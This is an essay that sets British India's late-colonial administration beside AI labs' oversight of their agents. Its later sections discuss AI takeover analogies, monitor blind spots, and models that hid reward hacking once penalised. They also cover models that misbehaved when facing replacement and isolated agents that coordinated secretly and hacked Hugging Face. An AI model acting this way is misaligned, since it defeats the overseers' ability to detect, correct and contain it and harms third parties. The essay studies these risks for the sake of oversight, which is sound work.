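In the autumn of 1946 Wavell, a field marshal, judged that the British could control India until the spring of 1948 at most. He proposed a phased withdrawal, which he called the Breakdown Plan. *Wavell's Breakdown Plan, 1945-47* (Chawla) describes the version he presented to ministers in London that December. Under this plan, the British governors, senior officials and troops would leave Bombay, Madras, Orissa and the Central Provinces within three or four months. The government would concentrate its remaining staff and soldiers in the north, where it expected the most violence, and leave the whole country by 31 March 1948.

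One reason Wavell gave was that he could no longer call the bluff of Congress ministers, who had repeatedly got their way by threatening to resign. He said he was in no position to run their provinces under section 93, as governors had done in 1939.

Ministers objected to the plan, saying that the provinces were still Britain's legal responsibility and that a retreat in stages would encourage India to split. On 3 January 1947 a cabinet committee insisted that Britain was making a voluntary transfer of power, not a "withdrawal under pressure". Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, called the attitude of Wavell and the cabinet defeatist. Attlee had already decided to replace Wavell. Lord Mountbatten recalled in a lecture published by King's College London that Attlee had offered him the post on 18 December, and that a definite time limit seemed to him to give some hope.

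Attlee announced the time limit on 20 February. Britain would leave by June 1948, three months later than Wavell had proposed.

Cripps defended the decision in the Commons on 5 March (Hansard, 1947). He said that the government had only two options: name a date for leaving, or rebuild the services, send more troops and stay for 15 to 20 years. He argued that no shorter period would make Indian officers look to Britain for their careers. He ruled out keeping responsibility for India indefinitely, into a period when "we had not the power to carry it out".

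The loyalty of Indian officers, who made up about half the men in the senior services, changed without any revolt because their career prospects changed. They had obeyed through 1942, when they could still expect Britain to pay and promote them. Once the government had promised to leave, their next employer would be an Indian party, and Cripps said that they naturally began to look to it. British officers faced a similar problem, since London had warned new recruits in 1946 that their posts might end at any time (Hansard 1946). The government stopped recruiting in June 1946, partly because Indian politicians would have read further recruitment as a sign that Britain meant to stay.

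### What officers in the Punjab knew

By late 1946 the old complaint that officers did not know what was happening no longer applied in the Punjab. Penderel Moon, who had served there in the ICS, wrote that the province's calm at the time "deceived no one" and that Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs were all collecting arms. The governor, Sir Evan Jenkins, a former ICS officer who had helped Wavell draft the Breakdown Plan, warned in October that Hindus in Lahore felt ready for a fight and wanted to provoke one. The province's coalition ministry resigned at the beginning of March 1947, and Jenkins took over under section 93 on the day that Cripps spoke. Massacres had already begun, and the violence grew far worse when the Punjab was divided in August. Estimates of the dead run from about 200,000 to a million or more.

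Coombs (2011), in *State Change in the Punjab*, studied the memoirs of British ICS officers who served there in the 1930s and 1940s. She argues that they had much less authority than their reputation suggested and governed through local networks of control, which is also why local government in the Punjab changed so little after they left. If she is right, the officers' control depended on local men who had their own communities to think of once those communities were at war.

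Most of the officers wrote their memoirs decades later, when they had careers to defend, and their accounts are very similar. Coombs treats the similarity as evidence that the service shared a belief that violence was part of India's nature. That belief also suited the officers, because it meant nobody could blame them for failing to prevent the violence. The memoirs are therefore better evidence of how officers explained 1947 than of what they could have done about it.

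### Was it a shortage of officers?

Potter argued that Britain gave up India after 1945 because it was short of manpower. Britain needed more officers than it could supply for most of the period after 1914, and by 1947 it had about 500 Britons in the Indian Civil Service, fewer than half as many as in 1922. This shortage explains why ministers thought they would need 15 years to rebuild. But the total number of officers barely changed, because Indians filled the gaps. The shortage of British officers therefore threatened British rule only if Indian officers would not enforce it.

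Comparing the two crises of the 1940s makes the difficulty plainer.

| Means of control | August 1942 | Winter of 1946–47 |
|---|---|---|
| British ICS officers | About 570 | About 500 |
| British troops | Wartime reinforcements | Going home |
| Indian forces | Obeyed almost everywhere | A recent naval mutiny, and doubts about the army |
| Most provincial governments | Governors and officials | Elected ministers |
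| Congress leaders | In prison | In the central government |

The number of British officers fell by about an eighth between the two dates, while the government went from crushing a revolt to doubting that it could run a province. The other rows changed much more. The promise to leave also caused part of the shortage, because it put off recruits and later gave ministers a reason to stop looking for them.

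Beaglehole's explanation that officers had turned from rulers into servants fits the period after 1937 well. It is weaker for the war years, when most governors and officials took back their old powers. The officers' new role mattered most after the 1946 elections, because ministers backed by millions of voters were much harder to dismiss than the ministers of 1937.

The evidence is similar for the princely states, which Congress ministers did not govern. *The political department and the retraction of paramountcy in India 1935-1947*, a Rhodes University thesis, finds that a lack of manpower badly hampered the officers who dealt with the princes, but that Britain's incoherent policy towards the states hampered them more.

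### Did the empire run out of collaborators?

In 1972 Ronald Robinson proposed a theory of empire, from its start to its end, that began from bargains like the one with Oudh's landlords. He argued that a colonial power could never send enough people to rule by itself, so it needed local collaborators, a word he meant neutrally. They worked with it as long as they gained more by cooperating than by refusing. Nationalists won by drawing collaborators away, and when the rulers ran out of them, they left by choice or by necessity. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, quote him asking how "a handful of European pro-consuls" managed to manipulate whole societies, and how quite small nationalist elites then persuaded them to leave.

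Much of what happened in India fits this explanation. The headmen and land buyers Epstein describes stopped benefiting from good relations with the government in 1938. By 1946, Indian officers and soldiers could expect little further benefit from them either. Robinson also links the end of British rule to its beginnings, when the East India Company hired secretaries and runners who had served earlier rulers.

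The princes are a problem for the theory. They gained from British rule to the end, and most would have liked it to continue, but Cripps told the Commons that Britain's rights and obligations towards them would lapse. Having willing collaborators was not enough to save the empire, because by 1946 Britain needed politicians who could win elections. The theory is also hard to test, because when a regime falls, people can always say that its collaborators had deserted it. To use the theory as more than a description, a historian would have to show in advance which groups the government could not do without.

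Bührer and colleagues object that Robinson concentrated on elites and drew too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised. They point out that colonial states usually used force when cooperation broke down, often while still bargaining with other groups. By 1942 Britain had lost the cooperation of India's largest party, but it stayed for five more years because soldiers and police still obeyed.

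### Had Britain lost its power or given it away?

Some of the causes had nothing to do with the administration. India had been in debt to Britain before the Second World War, but Britain paid for much of India's war effort on credit and owed India about £1.3 billion by the end of the war. British conscripts wanted to go home, and Cripps noted that MPs of all parties were pressing ministers to release them. On the afternoon of his speech, the Commons heard that power stations had less than 17 days' supply of coal and that Australia and New Zealand were giving Britain money to ease its war debts. A government in that position was unlikely to send an army to India for 15 years.

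Party politics mattered less than it might seem. Labour had promised Indian self-government before it won the 1945 election, but Churchill's wartime coalition had also offered it in 1942. The Conservatives supported self-government too in their amendment of March 1947, printed in Hansard's *India Government Policy*. They objected that an "arbitrary date" would make a workable constitution harder to reach, and that the government was ignoring its obligations to minorities. Lord Halifax, a former Conservative viceroy, disliked the policy but was unwilling to oppose it.

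Britain chose self-government as its goal for India while it still had the power to refuse. It announced the goal in 1917, gave up control of the provinces by law in 1935, and offered full independence in 1942, a few months before it put down a revolt. Nationalists pressed hard for self-government from the start, but no British government in those years was in immediate danger of losing India.

In June 1946 the cabinet refused to set a date for leaving and said it would keep its responsibilities until Indian leaders agreed. Eight months later the Indian leaders had still not agreed, but the cabinet set a date anyway. In the meantime, Wavell had told ministers that Britain would lose control by the spring of 1948. He was arguing for his own plan, and Cripps was trying to win a vote, so both had a motive to make the position sound hopeless. But the ministers who called Wavell defeatist had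 the opposite motive, and they accepted almost the same deadline. Britain could probably have stayed longer only by using far more force, on a scale that neither Parliament nor the voters would have accepted.

*Decolonization* (Jansen and Osterhammel, 2017) describes how colonial governments hoped to hand over power peacefully, over decades, to leaders they trusted, and how rarely this happened. In India the government met its fifteen-year target for the staff of the Indian Civil Service almost to the month, but it had no comparable timetable for handing over the state. Mountbatten arrived in March 1947 and brought the date of departure forward by ten months. The new governments took power in August without knowing exactly where the border between them ran, and the British published it two days later.

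## How closely does the staff of an AI lab resemble a colonial cadre?

People who write about AI risk have used colonial history, usually with the AI as the coloniser. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) used three invasions to argue that a small AI system might take over the world without overwhelming technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had brought down an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese troops, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. The invaders' technology was only somewhat better than their opponents', and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did.

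Readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo first limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. The objection still has force for Mexico, where smallpox spread during the war, and for Peru, where Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Afonso's conquests support the argument better, because he had no help from an epidemic or a civil war.

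In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brought the invaders allies for the next battle. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. The East India Company fits this account too, since Clive won Bengal partly through a secret agreement with one of the nawab's generals.

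In the discussion of the talk, one participant pointed out that the Spaniards at first didn't speak the local languages, so they ruled through local elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Another replied that this must have given them "fairly low fidelity control". A comparison with the staff of an AI lab has to start with administration rather than conquest, because the staff already have formal command of their agents and the difficulty is keeping it.

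The reverse comparison, with humans as the smaller group, is much less familiar. The best-known similar comparison is a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest, some will say whatever pleases the child, and some have plans of their own, but the child can't tell them apart. Like a new colonial collector, the child has authority over people who know more. But the child chooses only one person, while colonial governments had to control thousands of subordinates in several layers.

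### How many agents does each employee have?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough of its own figures to test the comparison. It released many of them while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to show that Claude gets a lot done.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once in August 2026, all doing research or engineering on its busiest internal platform. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That comes to 5.7 agents per employee. The Indian Civil Service had about 390 civil subordinates per officer in 1931, so Anthropic would have needed about two million agents to match it. The 30,000 agents would match that ratio if only 77 people were in charge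 of them.

The figure of 5.7 understates the ratio in two ways. Many employees work in sales, finance or recruitment and have little to do with research agents. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* puts the technical share of the staff at 56 percent, which would mean about ten agents per technical employee. Agents can also run day and night. If an average of 30,000 were running throughout the week, each would work 168 hours, over four times an employee's 40.

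*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which also counts hours, found that by August the agents in interactive sessions, which an employee directs, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Financial Express gives the ratio in the research organisations as 19 to one. The six is close to the 5.7 only by coincidence, because the six counts hours in one kind of session and the 5.7 counts agents running on one platform.

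| Comparison | Subordinates or agents for each officer or employee |
|---|---|
| Indian Civil Service, civil staff, about 1931 | 390 |
| Indian Police, early 1930s | 275 |
| Anthropic, agents running at once, all employees | 5.7 |
| Anthropic, agents running at once, technical employees | 10 |
| Anthropic, interactive agents, by hours worked | 6 |
| Anthropic's research organisations, interactive agents, by hours worked | 19 |
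| Anthropic, all agents on the main platform, by hours, all employees | 24 |
| Anthropic, all agents on the main platform, by hours, technical employees | 42 |

The last two rows are estimates that assume a 40-hour week and a constant number of agents. Even the highest figure is about a ninth of the ICS ratio, and the lowest is about a seventieth. By this measure, the staff of an AI lab does not yet resemble a colonial cadre.

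This may change. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports that the value of the company's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. The number of agents may have risen less, since each agent may also have run for longer or used a more expensive model. But even a much slower rise would soon change the table. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a company scenario in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each person would then produce the output of 100 to 1,000 workers, a range that includes the ICS ratio.

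Cost pushed colonial governments to employ many local staff per officer, because a British officer cost as much as nearly seventy Indian employees. By Sunderland's figures, the British officers together earned about four times as much as all the Indians on the list. Anthropic's agents are not so cheap relative to its staff. Rai reports that the value of internal Claude use overtook the monthly cost of the staff, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. This comparison overstates the agents' relative cost, since TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts shares at nearly two-thirds of recent personnel costs, and the customer prices used to value Claude are probably well above what it costs Anthropic to run. Still, a developer that wanted seventy times as many agents would need the computing power to run them.

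Anthropic's hiring has come to resemble a colonial cadre's. Financial Express reports that juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of its technical hires, and Wilmers and colleagues found that managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment in new hires. Britain likewise wanted only enough Indian Civil Service (ICS) officers to fill the supervising posts. But Rai reports that Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold in 21 months, while the ICS stayed about the same size for decades. Young ICS officers also first learned the work by running part of a district. A developer that hires few juniors will need another way to produce experienced supervisors.

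### How many agents can one person oversee?

Robot researchers worked on this problem before AI agents existed. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep busy. In words:

fan-out = (time working alone + time needing attention) ÷ time needing attention

If an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a person's attention, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can keep busy, is 15 ÷ 3 = 5, and a sixth agent has to wait. With twenty agents, the person needs an hour to attend to each one once, so each agent works alone for 12 minutes of the hour and spends the other 48 waiting or receiving instructions.

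Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic found agents in interactive sessions spend around 80 percent of session time waiting for human input. This doesn't necessarily mean that each employee has many sessions open, since one session left open during meetings and overnight could wait just as long. But the figure does show that more agents of this kind would add little unless each needed less attention. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who faced "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

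One way to raise the ratio to 390 is to let agents work alone for longer. If each agent needs 3 minutes of attention at a time, one person can direct 390 of them only if each can work alone for about nineteen and a half hours. That person could give each agent instructions in 3 minutes but could hardly check a day's work. Checking still matters because when the research institute Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own real tasks in November, none met the standard it expects of its employees (*Our latest work*, 2026).

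Colonial governments put subordinates in charge of other subordinates. A collector in the Indian Civil Service (ICS) directly supervised between four and eight tahsildars, close to the six or so agents an Anthropic employee has now. The rest of his 390 subordinates were further down the hierarchy. If one person directs seven agents, each of those directs seven more, and each of those directs another seven, the total is 7 + 49 + 343 = 399. A developer that reached the ICS ratio this way would have direct contact with fewer than 2 percent of its agents.

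### Agents set over other agents

Developers have already built small versions of this, including one that Anthropic's engineers described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent received a question, planned the research and started several subagents, each of which searched for part of the answer. The lead agent then combined their findings. Early versions sometimes started fifty subagents for a simple question. The engineers also recommended letting subagents save some results directly to files, because findings could lose accuracy when passed between agents.

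The lead agent has two of the powers that made colonial intermediaries important. Like a tahsildar, it turns a general order into particular tasks, and like an interpreter, it decides how much of the answer to pass on. When results are saved to files, the staff can read them without going through the lead agent, much as the accountant-general's separate books let the provincial government get information without relying on the collector.

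Agents also inspect other agents' work. Rai reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to write and review code, run experiments, and automate evaluations and safety audits. Copies of similar models may therefore do the work, check it and assess whether the checking is safe. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models or by people, and that models better at recognising their own text had a stronger bias. Those models are now old, and preferring one's own summaries is different from overlooking one's own bugs. Still, the study suggests how a check could fail without the kind of bribe the Guntur accountants had to give their inspectors, since a reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the writer will not catch them.

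Automated systems also filter which problems reach people. Mint reports that a monitor checks every agent action on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system checks completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to a person.

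Clerks in colonial Africa had a similar power in choosing which petitions an official saw first. But they worked among the people they reported on and could charge them for access to the official. Anthropic's monitors are separate from the agents they watch, which makes them more like the Madras surveyors, who had their own department. That separation is a weaker safeguard, though, if the monitors and agents use the same underlying model.

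The share of work that agents lead has also grown. Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 it does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at AL4, or "leading", for 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Moving from AL3 to AL4 is a little like moving from direct rule, where a tahsildar carried out the collector's instructions, to indirect rule, where an emir made his own decisions within limits and showed the Resident his accounts.

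AI agents only partly resemble colonial intermediaries. They now pass on orders, check work and filter reports, as tahsildars, inspectors and clerks did. But headmen and emirs had authority over their neighbours that the British had not given them and could not easily take away, whereas an agent has authority over other agents only because a developer's staff set it up that way.

People also still do most of the work of choosing goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in judging which goals to pursue. In India the colonial government likewise made the big decisions, such as how much revenue each estate owed. Making those decisions gave it little protection in Guntur, where the villages and the collector's staff defeated the revenue demand by changing the facts it was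 based on.

### Who reads the records, and who wrote them?

The staff of an AI lab most resemble a colonial cadre in how little they can see of what they oversee. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agents' work. They estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Financial Express reports that engineers and researchers would need 424 hours a week. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9 percent, which is also the share of a thousand villages that a collector could visit in one winter.

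The 424 figure is only a rough guide. Financial Express also gives 43 hours for finance staff and 35 for sales staff, which is about a whole working week, not half of one. But the true figure for engineers would have to be less than a tenth as large before they could read everything, and even then they would have no time for anything else.

Staff have responded by building tools to watch their agents. Business Today reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on this kind of "meta-work", which includes setting up and supervising agents, rose from 10 to 22 percent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Monitoring tools save reading time by leaving things out, as the district officer's registers did. He could rely on those registers only as far as he could trust whoever compiled them.

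Checks on quality have a similar weakness. Wilmers and colleagues compared code by Claude with code by people, using measures such as how often somebody later deleted the code, removed it because of a bug or reversed the change. Financial Express reports that they found no significant difference. These measures count only faults that somebody noticed. If the agent that wrote the code and the agent that reviewed it both miss a flaw, the code stays in place and looks sound, just as a village that hid 150 acres and paid its reduced tax on time looked honest.

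Code has a check that a land register lacked, because programs have to run and users complain when they fail. In that respect it is more like the cash in a tahsil treasury, which a collector could check by counting. Much of an AI lab's other work is harder to test. If an agent reports that an experiment showed no effect, the staff may have no reason to repeat it, and a wrong conclusion could lead them to drop a good idea without anyone noticing the mistake.

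The figure of 26 percent has this problem too. Mint reports that Anthropic built its measure from internal work records, such as Slack messages. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings, so Claude helped to judge how much of the work Claude led. There is no sign that the ratings are dishonest, and the trend is so steep that moderate errors would not hide it. But ratings from an independent rater would be better evidence than a second reading by the same model.

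Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives staff a record that no collector had. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tested how far OpenAI could rely on this record. They trained a model on coding tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model that read its reasoning caught much more of this cheating than one that saw only its actions. They then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. Something similar could happen in Ganjam, where the clerk who pointed out suspicious entries also taught the village accountants what his office looked for.

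Anthropic's staff cannot tell from the 50 cases that reach them each week how many serious ones they are missing. If 1 percent of the 100,000 flagged transcripts contained something serious, there would be 1,000 such transcripts a week, and the staff would see at most 50 of them. If only 50 were serious, the staff might see them all, but their week would look the same. They could tell the two situations apart by reading some of the other transcripts at random, as a collector picked a field on the map and walked to it. If 1 percent were serious, a random sample of 300 would include at least one serious case about 95 percent of the time. This works only if the reader can recognise a serious case, which is harder when the agents know more about the work than the reader does.

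Knowledge of the subject helps people to direct agents too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it. The more a person knew about the field, the more work Claude did per instruction. This is in some tension with the finding by Wilmers and colleagues that Anthropic's hiring managers now give more weight to autonomy and judgment, relative to technical expertise. The ICS also recruited generalists and moved them every year or two. As a result, many collectors had to ask the sheristadar what the accounts meant.

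Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of employees. The Madras government learned the truth about Guntur only after it sent Walter Elliot from outside the district. The evaluators would have the advantage of being there before anything went wrong. But they would face the same volume of records, and if they relied on Claude's summaries, they would lose part of the independence that made Elliot useful.

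Collectors often lacked a fact because nobody had written it down, whereas an AI lab's staff will more often have it on file without knowing it is there. The effect can be the same, but the lab can search its records once it has a reason to.

### What OpenAI's agents arranged among themselves

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity skills, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

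OpenAI did not find out about the attack in time to stop it. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI later paused some of its training.

The incident resembles the 1857 revolt in that separate units could communicate and act together without orders from above. The Bengal Army's officers knew what each regiment was supposed to be doing, but sepoys in different regiments kept in touch through letters, guards and men on leave. OpenAI likewise knew which task each agent had, but the agents had a channel of their own. After the revolt, the British tried to make regiments so different from each other that they would not combine. OpenAI had relied on isolating the agents,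 which is a stronger barrier if it works, but a single shared channel was enough to get around it.

The sepoys had grievances over pay, status and religion, and many wanted a better employer, whereas METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. This makes the incident more like Guntur, where the staff cooperated to satisfy the government's checks, than like Meerut. An AI workforce that cooperated in this way could do a lot of damage while appearing to do its job.

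One incident is also limited evidence. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking skills, so they were more likely to attack something than agents that write ordinary software. The numbers also don't show whether agents joined because they saw others joining, which was the crucial mechanism among the sepoys at Ambala and Meerut. The agents' unsanctioned coordination therefore only partly resembles the colonial cases. They got round their separation in a similar way, but there is no evidence that they had anything like a common grievance or wanted to change who was in charge.

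Agents have continued to overstep since July. Epoch AI's list of recent work includes an incident report on three events in October 2026, when agents attempted exploits on its website during another organisation's alignment evaluation, a test of how agents behave. Here too, the agents' actions reached a third party outside the test.

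## Where does the comparison fail?

An AI lab resembles a colonial service mainly in its layers of command and in how little the people at the top can see. Unlike a colonial government, a lab can alter its subordinates and record everything they do. But its AI subordinates may all be copies of one model, they produce work faster than anyone can read it, and they may become better than their supervisors at the skills needed to supervise them.

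### Training, retraining and stopping

A colonial government had to take people largely as it found them. It could pay a collector more or replace a headman with his cousin, but it could not change what either of them wanted. Dismissing one corrupt sheristadar, or head clerk, would have done nothing about the sheristadar in the next district. A developer, by contrast, shapes a model before the model does any work. Training makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that it produces more of whatever scores well. If the developer's agents turn out to cheat, the developer can retrain the model or return to an earlier version, and the change reaches every copy.

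A developer can also stop its agents, whereas a colonial government could not stop its clerks without losing revenue. The people it dismissed could still talk to others, and the sepoys disbanded in 1857 carried the news home. A stopped agent can't communicate unless it has left a message or a copy of itself behind.

Training is probably the lab's greatest advantage over a colonial administration, but it corrects only what the staff can detect. In OpenAI's coding experiment, penalties often led the model to hide its cheating rather than stop.

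The threat of retraining might also do harm. *Against Coercion* (2026) asks the reader to imagine waking up as a highly intelligent being whose designers say they will destroy it unless it adopts their values. The essay argues that the natural response is mistrust, not sincere agreement. It admits that this is a guess from human psychology, but there is some experimental support. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites simulated tests in which models from several developers misbehaved after learning that they faced replacement. In those tests, models reliably behaved well only when they faced no such threat and had no goal that conflicted with their instructions. A rumour about fetters likewise helped to start the mutiny at Meerut. The power to retrain therefore makes the lab's position much easier than a colonial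 officer's only if agents don't act on the prospect of it.

### A complete record

A district officer's files contained what a clerk had decided to write down, but a developer can store every instruction an agent receives, every file it opens and every command it runs, without relying on the agent to report them. Nobody recorded what the sheristadar of Guntur said to the village accountants, whereas METR could count the messages OpenAI's agents had exchanged on their unauthorised board.

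The staff can also rerun an agent from an earlier point in its work with one detail changed, such as an added sign that nobody is watching, and see whether it behaves worse. A colonial collector could not run this test on a village, because he could visit only as himself and the villagers knew he was there.

A log shows what an agent did but may not show why. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why a supervisor may lack information. Each agent works from a limited window of text that its supervisor may not have seen. Nobody can easily translate a model's weights into reasons. And a model may not reveal its reasoning, or may come to reason in a form other than words. Storing that text solves much of the first problem for a lab's staff, though not for one agent supervising another. The other two problems remain. Complete logs still make supervision easier for the lab, as long as the agents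 can't alter them.

### Copies of one model

After the Peel Commission, the British could keep their Indian regiments apart because the soldiers came from different places and religions, but copies of one AI model have no such differences. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes an earlier observation that a developer can copy a trained system as often as it likes, and every copy will have the same faults.

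To see how much this weakens inspection, suppose agents write code containing 1,000 flaws and each reviewing agent misses 100 of them. The table shows how many flaws get past all the reviewers.

| Reviewers | Each misses different flaws at random | Half of each one's misses are common to all | All miss the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 100 |

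When the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, three reviewers together catch nearly every flaw. If they share half their blind spots, about 50 flaws get through however many reviewers the developer adds. The developer could use a reviewer trained by another company, the nearest equivalent to a regiment from a different province. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the reviewers would probably still share some blind spots.

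Copies may also find it easier to act together. The sepoys at Ambala needed letters and visitors to find out what their comrades would do. An agent that knows the others are copies could predict their actions by asking what it would do in their place. Isolating the agents would stop messages but not this kind of reasoning. It is unclear how well current models can reason this way, and agents from one developer don't always act alike. In July 2026, about 500 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents stayed out of the attack.

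Uniformity has one benefit, because when the staff find a fault in one copy, they learn about all the others. Madras learned nothing about its other districts from Elliot's inquiry in Guntur. But if the staff miss the fault, every copy has it at the same time. On balance, uniformity makes the lab's position harder, since a colonial government seldom faced the same failure in every district on the same day.

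### Speed

Messages between an AI lab's staff and its agents don't take six months by sea, but the agents do a great deal before anyone can read about it. Anthropic's monitoring figures for August 2026 work out to roughly one decision every 80 seconds for each running agent. At that rate, all the agents together would make about 80 million decisions between 6 p.m. on a Friday and 6 a.m. on Monday.

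Kolt argues that human supervision can't be enough at the speed and scale of AI systems. He cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who call it circular to ask people to monitor systems built to outperform people. He calls AI monitors a promising but risky answer, because the more people trust them, the more damage a failure would do.

The Company's directors could not pause events in Bengal while a letter was at sea, whereas a developer can make its agents wait until somebody has read their proposals. Waiting reduces output, and competition between developers makes that loss matter more. The agents' speed makes supervision harder, but the staff can control how much harder by deciding when the agents must wait.

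### Arms and skill

Colonial officers often knew less than their subordinates about land, law and language. They could survive this ignorance because their subordinates seldom had better weapons and because the officers had a reserve of force, such as the troops overseas in 1857 and, afterwards, nearly all the artillery in India.

The British kept guns from the sepoys, and those guns did not become easier to steal as the sepoys improved at their ordinary work. A lab's equivalent reserve is control of its computers, including the electricity, the model's weights and the permissions that determine what an agent can reach. This control is strong, and a government could still cut off a data centre's power without knowing much about software. But software protects most of the rest, and agents are increasingly good at writing software and finding holes in it.

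This difference makes the lab's position harder and probably grows with time. In the nineteenth century, new weapons generally widened the colonial powers' advantage. Better models could narrow the lab's advantage, unless the staff use the models to strengthen their defences faster than the models learn to get through them.

### Subjects left alone

Colonial governments demanded so little of most of their subjects that a district officer could misunderstand nearly everything about the million people in his district and still get through a year without serious trouble.

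A lab can't leave its AI workforce alone, because it uses what the agents produce. Undetected errors in their code or research can end up in the product and in its successor. Villages in Guntur cost the government money, but their false registers did not make the next generation of clerks worse.

This dependence also makes it harder for the staff to stop the agents. A province could forgive a district's revenue after a bad harvest at little risk to itself. A developer that halted its agents for a year would probably fall behind its competitors, so its staff have a reason to explain away a warning.

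A lab can keep order more easily than a colonial administration could, because AI agents have no families or villages. Most of what mattered in 1857 and 1929 happened in barracks, markets and homes where officers seldom went, whereas an agent without a task does nothing. OpenAI's agents had to create their own meeting place before they could act together.

### Can a developer pay its agents?

Colonial rulers often secured the cooperation of intermediaries by giving them something they wanted, such as a commission or a throne. Robinson's theory of collaborators and much of the economics of delegation depend on such bargains.

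Principal-agent theory calls whoever hands over a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent, a much older use of the word than "AI agent". It assumes that the agent has his own interests and knows things the principal doesn't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic account of the costs. The principal pays to monitor the work, the agent bears the cost of giving guarantees, and some loss remains despite both.

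Rauba and colleagues illustrate the usual remedy with a gold mine whose owner can't see whether a miner works hard. A good strike is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good strike from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage the miner has no reason to work hard, so the owner pays the minimum, which is nothing in this example, and expects $1,000. If she offers him $100 for a good strike, hard work becomes worthwhile to him. Her expected return rises to $1,500, or about $1,433 after an average bonus of $67. Cornwallis gave the Company's collectors similar incentives.

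Pay works as a remedy only if the worker wants money and dislikes effort. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A developer could train a model to value resources of its own and then pay it in them. But Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who objects that this would create the conflicts of interest that the law of agency tries to solve. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also points out that a human representative who misbehaves can be fined or imprisoned, while a software agent can't.

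AI agents are not lazy or greedy, but they may still not do what their developers want. According to *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), this is because people find it hard to state their goals completely, and a model picks up goals from several sources, some of which contradict each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" that closes customers' complaints without solving them. An agent may also act on a web page that its user has never seen and would not have believed. Kolt adds that many failures come from a lack of competence, as when a customer-service agent gets the company's policy wrong in an unfamiliar case, whereas a village accountant who hid 150 acres understood what the register was for.

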